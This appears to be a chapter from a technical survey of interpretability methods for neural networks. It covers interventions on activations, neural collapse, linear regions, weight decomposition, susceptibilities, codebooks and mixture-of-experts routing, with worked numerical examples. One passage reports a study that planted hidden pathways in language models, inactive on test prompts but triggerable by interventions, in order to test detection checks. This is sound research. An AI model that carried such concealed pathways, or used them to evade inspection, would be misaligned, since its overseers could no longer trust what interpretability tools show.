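Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition, so the test may reject explanations that its own proponents accept. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions, but also say the examples have advanced the field. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop interchange interventions, is an author of both papers. The numerical example is valid either way, but how often real interventions succeed in this way is still an open question.

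### Activations outside the normal range

The answer depends partly on how often interventions create activations that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid even within one cluster. Suppose a cluster fills a disc of radius 1 around (10, 0). The points (11, 0) and (10, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (11, 0) with the second coordinate of (10, 1) gives (11, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Enough swaps of single coordinates will produce a point outside almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

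Grant and colleagues also examined three common methods in language models: shifting activations by the difference between two averages, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a form of distributed alignment search. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This can be harmless. In the example with x, changing only the first coordinate creates an abnormal activation but does not affect the output. Setting the second coordinate to -2 activates a route that natural inputs don't activate, and Grant and colleagues call this kind of change *pernicious*. Whether such a change matters depends on the claim being made. An operator may not care which route a steering method uses if it works reliably, but a researcher who wants to explain how the network normally works does.

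Interpolation and centroid steering can both create abnormal activations, because a point between two clusters or a cluster's centroid may be unlike anything the network produces. Janiak and colleagues argue that most of their interpolations stay close to the sphere on which normal activations lie. But the midpoint of two activations of equal length at right angles is only 71% as long as either of them. The flat stretches near the two ends, where the activations are close to real ones, are therefore better evidence about normal operation than the exact position of the jump. Swapping whole activations avoids this problem where the swap is made, but a real activation may still be unusual in combination with the activations at other positions in a different prompt.

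Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The models' tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then repeated the intervention with the pathways switched off to see whether its success had depended on them.

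Distance from normal activations was a poor indicator that an intervention had worked through a hidden pathway. Interventions on pronoun choice that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to leave the activation closer to its natural neighbours than other successful interventions did. An activation can therefore lie in a dense part of a cluster and still produce the right output through the wrong pathway.

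Liu and Chen had more success with a check on the later layers. They recorded each later neuron's normal range on prompts that lead to the same answer, then repeated the intervention while holding every neuron within its range and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. They scored the check by how well it ranked wrong-route successes above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

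Searching for an intervention made the problem worse. In the pronoun task, in models with hidden pathways that the check could detect, those pathways supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes. The search rewards any direction that gives the required output, whether or not it works through the normal route.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on pushing later neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one version of the "is" or "are" task, in which Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the direction that normally carries the information. They describe these cases as candidates for a wrong mechanism. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia give some support to Wu and colleagues, but the check could have missed interventions that depend on abnormal combinations of neurons.

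## Evidence from a network's weights

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read its weights to find which differences between two activations can affect the next step. A swapping experiment tests one pair of activations at a time, but reading a weight matrix covers every pair at once, including pairs that no input would produce.

### Differences that a matrix cancels, preserves or amplifies

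A typical layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed list of numbers $b$. For two activations, the $b$ terms cancel:

$$(Wh' + b) - (Wh + b) = W(h' - h)$$

The next step therefore registers the difference $h' - h$ only through $W$. Consider a matrix that turns three numbers into two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Difference between activations | Length | After multiplication by W | Length |
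|---|---|---|---|
| (1, -1, 0) | 1.41 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | (6, 0) | 6 |

Suppose one cluster has its centroid at (0, 0, 0) and another at (10, -10, 0). The centroids are 14 apart, but this matrix maps both to the same point. It maps two members of the first cluster, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), to points 6 apart. In the earlier network that tells cats from dogs, the output weights on the first coordinate are zero, so reading them would show that the network doesn't use the gap between its clusters.

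A matrix treats clusters as units only if it cancels the differences within each cluster and keeps the differences between clusters. Otherwise it passes on the differences within a cluster in proportion to their size, as reader B does. A nonlinear step, such as reader A's threshold, can also remove the differences within a cluster, or earlier layers may already have removed them.

Weights have limits as evidence too. When one matrix in a transformer cancels a difference between activations, the residual stream still carries that difference, so a researcher has to check the matrices of every later layer. The weights also don't show which activations occur. A matrix may greatly amplify a direction along which the activations from real inputs never differ.

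### Neural collapse

In the last layer of many image classifiers, the weights match the clusters almost perfectly. Such a classifier often stops making errors on the training images before training ends. Engineers commonly keep training it because the training loss also depends on how confident it is in the correct answers, so the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the last hidden layer during this phase, using three standard network designs and seven image datasets.

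They found four properties developing together and called them *neural collapse*. Let C be the number of classes, $\mu_c$ the average activation of the training images in class c, and $\mu_G$ the average over all classes. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of the activations around their own class means. The output layer has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class, and picks the class with the highest score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$. As training continues:

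- **Collapse within classes.** The activations in each class converge on their mean:

$$\Sigma_W \to 0$$

- **Equal spacing.** Measured from $\mu_G$, the class means become equally long, and the angle between any two of them becomes the same and as wide as possible:

$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_G \rVert - \lVert \mu_{c'} - \mu_G \rVert \to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c - \mu_G,\; \mu_{c'} - \mu_G) \to -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad (c \neq c')$$

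- **Alignment.** The output weights become proportional to the class means. If the rows of $W$ are the $w_c$ and the columns of $M$ are the $\mu_c - \mu_G$, then

$$\frac{W^\top}{\lVert W \rVert} - \frac{M}{\lVert M \rVert} \to 0$$

- **Choice of the nearest mean.** The class with the highest score becomes the one whose mean is closest:

$$\arg\max_c \,(w_c \cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert$$

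With three classes and $\mu_G$ at zero, for example, the means could be (1, 0), (-0.5, 0.87) and (-0.5, -0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If the output weights equal the means and the constants are zero, the activation (0.6, 0.5) gets scores of 0.60, 0.13 and -0.73. Its distances from the means are 0.64, 1.16 and 1.75, so the highest score belongs to the nearest mean. This follows from

$$\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_c \cdot h + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$$

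The term $\lVert h \rVert^2$ is the same for every class, and so is $\lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$ because of the equal spacing. The class with the smallest distance therefore has the largest $\mu_c \cdot h$ and, because of the alignment, the highest score.

Collapse and equal spacing describe the activations, while alignment and the choice of the nearest mean describe what the output layer does with them. Papyan and colleagues proved, for two common definitions of "best", that if the activations have collapsed and are equally spaced, the best possible output layer has the other two properties. This result connects the clusters to the network's computation, which a plot of activations can't do.

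On the training images, a fully collapsed network would meet the first two conditions of the working definition. All images in a class would have identical activations, so swapping them could not change anything, and a swap between classes would change the answer to the new class. On test images, Papyan and colleagues found that the networks' answers disagreed less often with the class of the nearest training mean as training continued. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the test activations of ResNet18, a standard classifier, did not collapse on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

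These findings are compatible because a test activation can lie far from every class mean and still be closest to the mean of the class the network predicts. Its exact position then affects the scores but not the predicted label. So the classes come close to being units if the relevant output is the predicted label, but not if it is the network's confidence.

Neural collapse gives weaker support to Shea's explanation of why networks answer correctly on new inputs. Test accuracy rose for 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset between the first epoch (a full pass through the training data) with no training errors and the last epoch. But it fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for one network on ImageNet, the largest dataset. *Limitations of Neural Collapse* also reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data. The neural collapse result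 also concerns only the last hidden layer, where Shea's argument was already most plausible.

Neural collapse also can't carry over in full to ordinary language models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as a phenomenon of classifiers that depends on the training loss, the optimisation process and having more parameters than the data require. A language model is a classifier of a sort, with one class for each possible next token, but the means of C classes can only be equally spaced in at least C - 1 dimensions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with 50,277 possible tokens and a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so its class means could not be equally spaced.

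Full collapse within classes would also make a language model's predictions worse. "The sky is" and "Her car is" can both continue with "blue", but only the second is likely to continue with "parked". If both contexts produced the same final activation, the model would have to give "parked" the same probability in each. Output weights could still partly align with average activations, but Papyan and colleagues measured only image classifiers, so their results don't show how strong this alignment is in language models.

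### Linear regions

Earlier layers don't end in a choice between labels, so a theory of their units needs some other way to divide up activation space. One candidate is the linear region, which depends on the network's gates instead of the distribution of its activations. A ReLU unit acts as a gate, closed when its weighted sum is negative and open otherwise. Take a layer with two such units, whose outputs the network then adds:

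$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 4), \quad y = u_1 + u_2$$

The gates switch on the lines $h_1 = h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2 = 4$, which cross at (2, 2) and cut the plane into four regions:

| Open gates | Condition | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $h_1 > h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2 > 4$ | $2h_1 - 4$ |
| First only | $h_1 > h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2 \leq 4$ | $h_1 - h_2$ |
| Second only | $h_1 \leq h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2 > 4$ | $h_1 + h_2 - 4$ |
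| Neither | $h_1 \leq h_2$ and $h_1 + h_2 \leq 4$ | 0 |

The network follows one linear formula in each region. N gates can have up to $2^N$ combinations. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proved that the inputs sharing a combination form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, because every gate contributes linear inequalities like the ones in the table.

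Clusters need not match these regions. The points (2.5, 2), (2, 1.5), (2, 2.5) and (1.5, 2) form a tight cluster, but each lies in a different region. The region with both gates open contains (2.5, 2) and all of two distant clusters, one around (10, 0) and one around (30, 0).

For the four points in the tight cluster, the output y is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so crossing a boundary changes little. A ReLU unit's output is zero when its gate switches, so the formula changes there but the output doesn't jump. This helps to explain why the gate counts near stable regions were so high. The two distant clusters share a region, but y is about 16 for one and 56 for the other. The working definition requires activations to get the same result, and those in one linear region generally don't, even though they go through the same calculation. A region meets that requirement only if its formula is constant,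 as it is when neither gate is open.

Azhar's polytopes avoid this problem because he defines them by the network's answer. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) start from the gates, but they don't treat single regions as units of meaning either, because large networks have far too many of them. They propose using groups of neighbouring regions that apply similar transformations. Each region has its own pattern of open and closed gates, and two regions that share a boundary differ in one gate. Their formulas will be similar unless that gate has unusually large weights. A network can then treat similar inputs similarly by sending them to nearby regions, which resembles Shea's argument from proximity.

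Black and colleagues clustered the codes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, by the number of digits in which they differ. An early layer had a cluster containing "http" and "https", and a later one had a cluster of terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The codes reflect the computation more closely than the raw distance between activations does, because they record which units each activation switches on. They are still approximate, because GPT-2's units switch gradually. But people again judged the clusters only by whether their members had an obvious theme.

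Another of their tests used the image classifier InceptionV1. For pairs of images, they divided the number of gates that differed by the distance between the activations. This ratio was slightly lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The difference grew in layers nearer the output and was absent in an untrained network. Training therefore puts somewhat more boundaries between classes than within them, but the effect is small, so most boundaries have little to do with class.

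Black and colleagues also predicted that a classifier would change its answer when an activation crossed densely packed boundaries, but this was only partly correct. When they scaled activations up, the answer often changed where boundaries were sparse. For example, scaling up the activation for a picture of a cougar eventually changed the answer to "cheetah". Counting gates is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the output.

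The proposal also shares a weakness with clustering. In the online discussion of *Interpreting neural networks through the polytope lens*, someone asked how groups of regions could represent what pictures of different things taken on sunny days have in common. One suggestion was that some subset of the gates is in the same state for all of them. One of the researchers replied that this was a major open question, and that clustering does not break activations into parts. Black and colleagues also found that many single directions kept a consistent meaning across regions, and they were unsure whether polytopes were worth the extra complexity.

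### Splitting the weights into parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights themselves. They write each matrix as a sum of *subcomponents*:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, $V_c$, and writes the result along another, $U_c$. The small matrix from the start of this section splits into two:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

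One part reads the sum of the first two coordinates and triples it, and the other copies the third coordinate.

Any matrix can be split in endless ways. Bushnaq and colleagues search for a split in which the language model needs as few subcomponents as possible on any given input. A second network estimates the importance of every subcomponent for each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). They multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, and train the split so that the language model's predictions change as little as possible. Some of these numbers are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the values that change the predictions most.

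The predictions have to hold under every combination of these partial removals, because removing everything at once can hide a dependence. If two subcomponents change the output by equal and opposite amounts, removing both has no effect, but removing only one does.

Their language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The split of its 24 main matrices has room for 38,912 subcomponents but uses only about 10,000, and an average of 205 matter for any one token. They measured the average loss on new text, where lower is better:

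| Weights in use | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 |
| Unimportant subcomponents reduced by random amounts | 2.84 |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original network had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training, and 3.02 after about 8%. The split therefore preserves much of the model's behaviour, but the degradation is not trivial. In the harsher adversarial test, the divergence between the altered and original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents evidently matter, although an adversary can also exploit interference that would rarely affect the model in practice.

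K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, but this method used a similar number of subcomponents when Bushnaq and colleagues varied how many were available. Between half and four times the original number available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by one count. In the same test, *transcoders*, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate a layer's computation, used more parts whenever more were available.

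### Pronouns and brackets

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that were enough to produce "her" with a probability of 0.895 when everything else was switched off. Four carry information about femaleness forward from "princess", and the other two detect the verb and favour a pronoun. But when an adversary chose how much of the other subcomponents to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005, so the six are far from a full account of how the model reaches its answer. With a set of 150 subcomponents, the probability was 0.443 under the same test.

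A similar search on "The prince lost" also found six subcomponents. When the researchers ran the princess sentence through those six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun by default. A cluster analysis might find one group of activations for each gender without revealing this asymmetry. The evidence is tentative because these six subcomponents also failed the adversarial test.

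Brackets are a clearer example. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents from the later layers reduced this to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols, such as ")", instead. It still predicted that something needed closing, but had lost some of the information about which symbol to use. A cluster for "inside angle brackets" would merge these two pieces of information, as the cluster for red circles merged colour and shape.

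Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, so that the model would complete them with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

### Grouping by joint importance

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but one mechanism may involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents that tend to be important for the same tokens. They choose the grouping that minimises the total length of a description,

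$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \left(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\right)$$

where k is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens for which group i is important, and $r_i$ is its size, counted in subcomponents. Each time a group is important, naming it costs $\log_2 k$ bits and describing its contents costs α for each member.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so a name takes 10 bits, and two single subcomponents are each important for 100 tokens, 90 of which they share. Keeping them apart takes 200 × (10 + α) = 2,000 + 200α bits. Merged, they are important for 110 tokens and take 110 × (10 + 2α) = 1,100 + 220α bits. Ignoring the tiny change in the length of a name, merging them takes fewer bits if α is below 45.

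The original question also applies to these groups. Two subcomponents may be important together because they form one mechanism, or because the same two tasks often occur together in the text. In mathematical writing, for example, a model often has to close brackets and predict symbols in the same passage. The number of groups also depends on α, much as the number of clusters depends on where an analyst cuts a tree, and the researchers didn't tune α carefully.

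This evidence is still a better starting point than a cluster of activations. The importance scores come from training that penalised any change in the output, which gives some reason to think that each member matters for the tokens in question. It is unclear whether the members work as one unit, but researchers could test this on inputs that require one member and not the other. The current method also compares importance only at the same token, so it misses some mechanisms, such as induction heads, where the query and key usually operate at different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found most subcomponents understandable on their own and rarely used the groups.

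### Clusters of responses to changes in the weights

Instead of taking the weights apart, researchers can vary them slightly and record what happens. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, did this with Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They sampled many sets of weights close to the trained ones, favouring those with a low loss. For each attention head C, and each token y that follows a context x in real text, they computed the *susceptibility*

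$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big)$$

Here w is a set of weights, $\phi_C$ is a quantity measured at the head, $\ell_{xy}$ is the model's loss on y after x, and L is its average loss on all text. Suppose four sets of weights give values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for $\phi_C$, and 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for $\ell_{xy} - L$. The covariance is -0.25, so the susceptibility is 0.25. A positive value means the model tends to predict y after x better, relative to other text, when the quantity at the head is higher. Susceptibility also estimates how the head would respond if the training data contained slightly more of this example.

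Gordon and colleagues listed each example's susceptibilities for all heads, then clustered these lists, rather than activations, for 780,000 examples. They linked each example to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low *conductance*, the share of a group's links that lead outside it. If the links of a group's members add up to 1,000 and 50 lead outside, the conductance is 0.05.

Many of the 510 clusters distinguish uses of the same symbol. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis fall into different clusters, as do decimal points and full stops that end sentences. These clusters therefore can't simply be groups of identical tokens, which even random networks produce. Half of the clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a larger Pythia model, and the clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

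Agreement with an autoencoder is weaker confirmation than it may appear, since both methods could be picking up the same regularities in the text. Gordon and colleagues' own theory allows for this. It writes each susceptibility as

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\, \chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{\chi}$$

where $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how far a pair of patterns in the text accounts for y following x, $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair, and $\bar{\chi}$ is a constant that makes the average zero. The patterns come entirely from the data, but they can separate examples only if the model responds to them. If $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is zero, that pair of patterns has no effect on the clusters.

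Susceptibility measures the model's response more directly than distance between activations does, because it always involves the loss, whereas activations can differ in ways that affect no prediction. But susceptibility is still a correlation across altered networks, which may use information that the trained network does not use. For example, if the trained network gives a coordinate a weight of exactly zero, small changes will make that weight non-zero, and the coordinate can then affect the loss.

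The clusters also don't divide up activation space. Each point represents a context together with the token that followed it, and the model computes its activations for the context before it receives that token. If "The house at the end of the street was" continues with "very" in one text and "in" in another, the activations that produce the two predictions are identical, but the susceptibilities can differ and the examples can fall into different clusters. Later layers therefore couldn't read membership of such a cluster from the activation.

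## Networks built with or without discrete units

Researchers can build discrete units into a network instead of inferring them. If a network that can pass on only discrete codes still does its task, the task can be done with such units. If a network that lacks a certain grouping but otherwise resembles the original fails the task, the grouping was probably needed. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, but the second kind has grouped neurons, not activations.

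### Replacing activations with codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took trained transformers and inserted a step that replaces activations with entries from a fixed list. The list is a *codebook*, and its entries, called *codes*, are vectors of the same length as the activations. The step measures the cosine similarity between the activation $a$ and each code $c_i$,

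$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

and passes on the sum of the k most similar codes. Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The activation (3, 1) has similarities of 0.95, 0.82 and 0.32, so with k = 1 the network passes on (1, 0), and with k = 2 it passes on (1.6, 0.8). The activation (30, 10) gives the same results because it points in the same direction.

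A codebook can carry far less information than an ordinary activation. One code from a list of 10,000 carries at most 14 bits and eight codes carry at most 91, compared with 16,384 bits for 1,024 numbers stored at the usual 16 bits each.

Training needs a workaround, because a tiny change in the activation usually leaves the choice of codes unchanged and so gives no indication of how to improve that choice. Tamkin and colleagues used the *straight-through estimator*, which passes corrections back through the step as if the step had copied its input. The only codes it adjusts are the chosen ones. They trained the whole network, including its original weights, to predict the next token. A second objective kept the chosen codes close to the activations they replaced.

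The first condition of the working definition now holds by design. Two activations that select the same codes have exactly the same effect through that step, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. How much of the network this covers depends on where the codebooks are. If every attention head and every MLP has one, the residual stream passes only the token's starting vector and codes to later layers. If only the attention heads have them, the MLPs still add ordinary activations to the stream.

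The design doesn't guarantee the second condition, that switching codes changes the output as predicted. Later weights might produce the same output for two different codes, just as they can for activations in two different clusters.

### Switching the state of a known machine

Tamkin and colleagues tested the second condition on a task with known states. An artificial machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each state has ten randomly chosen successors that are equally likely to come next. They trained four-layer transformers to continue sequences of these numbers, read one digit at a time, and measured how often the networks generated moves that the machine allows. Picking states at random would produce an allowed move about 10% of the time.

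| Location of codebooks | Codes passed on at each step | Allowed moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues used the network with one code at every step for the rest of their analysis. It is the easiest to interpret, but it lost about a third of its accuracy. The version that nearly matched the original passes on 128 codes at a time, which allows so many combinations that it is hardly discrete in practice.

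In the one-code network, many MLP codes were specific to one state. For example, one code responded to the 0 in 40. These codes detected particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons.

The researchers then replaced the active code with one for a different state and let the network continue. They measured how far its predictions were from those for the new state, averaged over 500 random pairs. Changing the codes in all the MLP layers shifted the predictions almost entirely to those for the new state. When the codes stood for both a state and the next digit, the predictions nearly matched those for the new state. Changing the codes in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The network apparently keeps several copies of the state, so the unit that controls its predictions is a set of codes across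 layers rather than a single code.

In later layers, different states increasingly shared a code. States that shared a code tended to have much more similar next-token predictions than random pairs of states did.

Some codes have no obvious use. Several attention heads had codes for all states that start with the same digit, such as 51, 52 and 53, although these states have nothing else in common. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that later layers may use these codes to identify the state, or that the codes may be left over from training. So even in a network built from discrete codes, a researcher has to switch a code to find out whether it matters.

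### Codes in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also added codebooks to two language models, a one-layer model trained on children's stories and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles. With eight codes per attention head, the larger model predicted 46.7% of tokens correctly, compared with 50.5% without codebooks. This was about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, which scored 46.8%. With 64 codes per head, the larger model's accuracy rose to 48.4%.

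To steer the models, the researchers looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text and picked by hand those that seemed to track a topic. They then activated these codes at every token while the model wrote. In each affected head, they replaced one of the eight codes with the topic code in one condition and all eight in the other.

| Topic | Texts mentioning it, no steering | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
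|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The codes clearly influence the topic, but the scoring was lenient. A text counted as being about video games if it contained "game", and about football if it contained any of several words, including "league" and "player". Replacing all eight codes also produces a vector that the network never produces by itself, since it normally picks eight different codes. The stronger results are therefore less informative about normal operation than the weaker ones. Because these models have codebooks only on their attention heads, information about the topic can also travel through the MLPs in continuous form.

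### Why codes don't settle the question for ordinary networks

A codebook network's accuracy shows that a network can do the task with codes, but not that the original network did it that way. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network, because fine-tuning adds the codes and also changes the weights.

Their control experiments give some idea of how much the weights had to change. In two of them, they left the original network as it was and trained only the codebooks on its attention heads, either to improve its predictions or to match its activations:

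| Network and measure | Original | Codes trained for prediction | Codes trained to match activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine, allowed moves | 96.8% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
| Children's stories, next token | 56.2% | 47.1% | 51.7% |
| Wikipedia, next token | 50.5% | 31.2% | 28.4% |

The last column is close to a centroid-substitution test on an ordinary network, because the codes are fitted to activations that training never pushed towards them. The losses suggest that these networks used differences between activations that are lost when codes replace the activations. On the state machine, the network could do almost as well with one code per head once its weights had adapted, but it evidently hadn't been relying on a single code per head before then.

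These controls are rough. They replaced the activations of every head in every layer, so small errors could build up, and they discarded the length of each activation, which an ordinary network may use. The researchers did not tune the settings exhaustively. In the story model, codes trained for prediction predicted worse than codes trained only to match activations, which suggests that training had not found the best codes. A network with real units could fail this test if the codebook divided its activations in the wrong places.

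A codebook network can also represent a continuous property, such as sentiment. Tamkin and colleagues point out that it could assign different codes to different degrees of the property. With enough codes, the network would respond to degree in many small steps, nearly as smoothly as reader B. Each code would still meet the first condition exactly, but describing the network in terms of "positive" and "negative" would miss most of what it does.

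An ordinary network can also have discrete units without a codebook. In one of their examples, a network computes three scores from the position x of an activation along a single direction:

$$(x,\; 2x - 1,\; 5x - 7)$$

The first score is highest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. If the network acts only on which score is highest, it sorts x into three categories, low, medium and high. The boundaries come from its learned weights, and nothing in its design requires them.

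### Routing in mixture-of-experts models

Some large language models are built to make discrete choices. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, several layers each have many MLPs, called *experts*, and a *router* sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation because the other experts don't run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose written reasoning Okcu and colleagues sorted into 12 clusters, has 32 experts in each layer and uses four for each token.

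A typical router has one vector $w_i$ for each expert. It scores the experts, keeps the set T of the k highest scores, and mixes the outputs of those experts:

$$s_i = w_i \cdot h, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

Here h is the token's activation, $E_i$ is the i-th expert and $g_i$ is its share of the mixture. The layer adds y to the residual stream. Suppose k is 2 and the scores of four experts are 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and -1.0. The router picks the first two and gives them shares of 0.73 and 0.27. If a slight change in h raises the third score to 1.01, the third expert replaces the second, with a share of about 0.27, and the output can jump.

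So the route affects later computation, which cluster analysis can't establish about a cluster. But tokens on the same route aren't necessarily treated alike. Each expert is an ordinary MLP whose output depends on the exact activation, and the shares also vary continuously. Two tokens on one route therefore go through the same calculation but generally get different results, as two activations in the same linear region do. The original activation also stays in the residual stream, where later layers can use it. Routes are therefore not computational units under the working definition unless differences within a route also have no effect on the experts' outputs.

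Routes need not match clusters that people can name. The router's boundaries are flat surfaces where two scores are equal, and nothing requires them to run through the gaps between clusters. Developers also commonly train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly over the experts so that none goes unused. This favors splitting a common category among several experts and combining rare ones, regardless of meaning. With 32 experts and four active, there are 35,960 possible routes through a single layer, so an analyst who searches them all should expect some to match almost any category by chance.

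To show convincingly that a route specialises in a category, a study would need two numbers: the share of the category's tokens that take the route, and the share of the route's tokens that belong to the category. The second is needed because an expert might receive 90% of all punctuation and still handle mostly other tokens. The same numbers from a router with random weights would provide a baseline. Even random networks keep occurrences of the same word together, so a category of a few words, such as punctuation marks or months, can match a route without any specialisation.

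Even a close match between the routing and a category such as punctuation would not show what the experts do with that category. Someone could test this by sending punctuation through other experts and checking whether the model's performance drops more on punctuation than on other tokens rerouted in the same way. If two experts had learned the same thing, switching tokens between them would have little effect, and the routing would be discrete without reflecting a meaningful difference in what the experts compute.

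### Clusters of neurons and clusters of activations

Research on recurrent networks, partly intended to explain the brain, has gone furthest in testing what happens when a grouping is missing. But it groups neurons rather than activations. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, a review of this research, explain the difference with a table that has a row for each neuron and a column for each input or experimental condition. For example:

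| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Neuron 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each column is an activation, the whole layer's response to one input. The four columns are equally spaced along a line, so they form no clusters. Each row is one neuron's response to all the inputs, and the rows form two perfect clusters, with neurons 1 and 2 in one and neurons 3 and 4 in the other. Swapping the rows and columns would give two clusters of activations and no clusters of neurons. So evidence that a network needs separate groups of neurons is not evidence that it sorts its inputs into groups.

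Neurons can also form groups that no recording of their activity reveals. Ostojic and Fusi describe each neuron by the weights on its incoming and outgoing connections, which makes it a point in *connectivity space*. Two neurons that respond similarly to every input may still have different outgoing weights.

### Resampling a network's neurons

In *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics*, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2021) tested whether such groups, which they call populations, are necessary. They trained recurrent networks on neuroscience tasks, then built new networks with similar statistics, some with separate populations and some without.

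Most of their networks were *low-rank*, meaning that a few pairs of vectors determine all the connections between neurons:

$$J = \sum_{r=1}^{R} m^{(r)} n^{(r)\top}$$

Each pair forms a feedback loop. The vector $n^{(r)}$ reduces the neurons' activity to one number, which $m^{(r)}$ feeds back to them at the next step. A short list of numbers therefore determines each neuron's role in the network: its entries in these vectors and the weights that connect it to the network's inputs and output.

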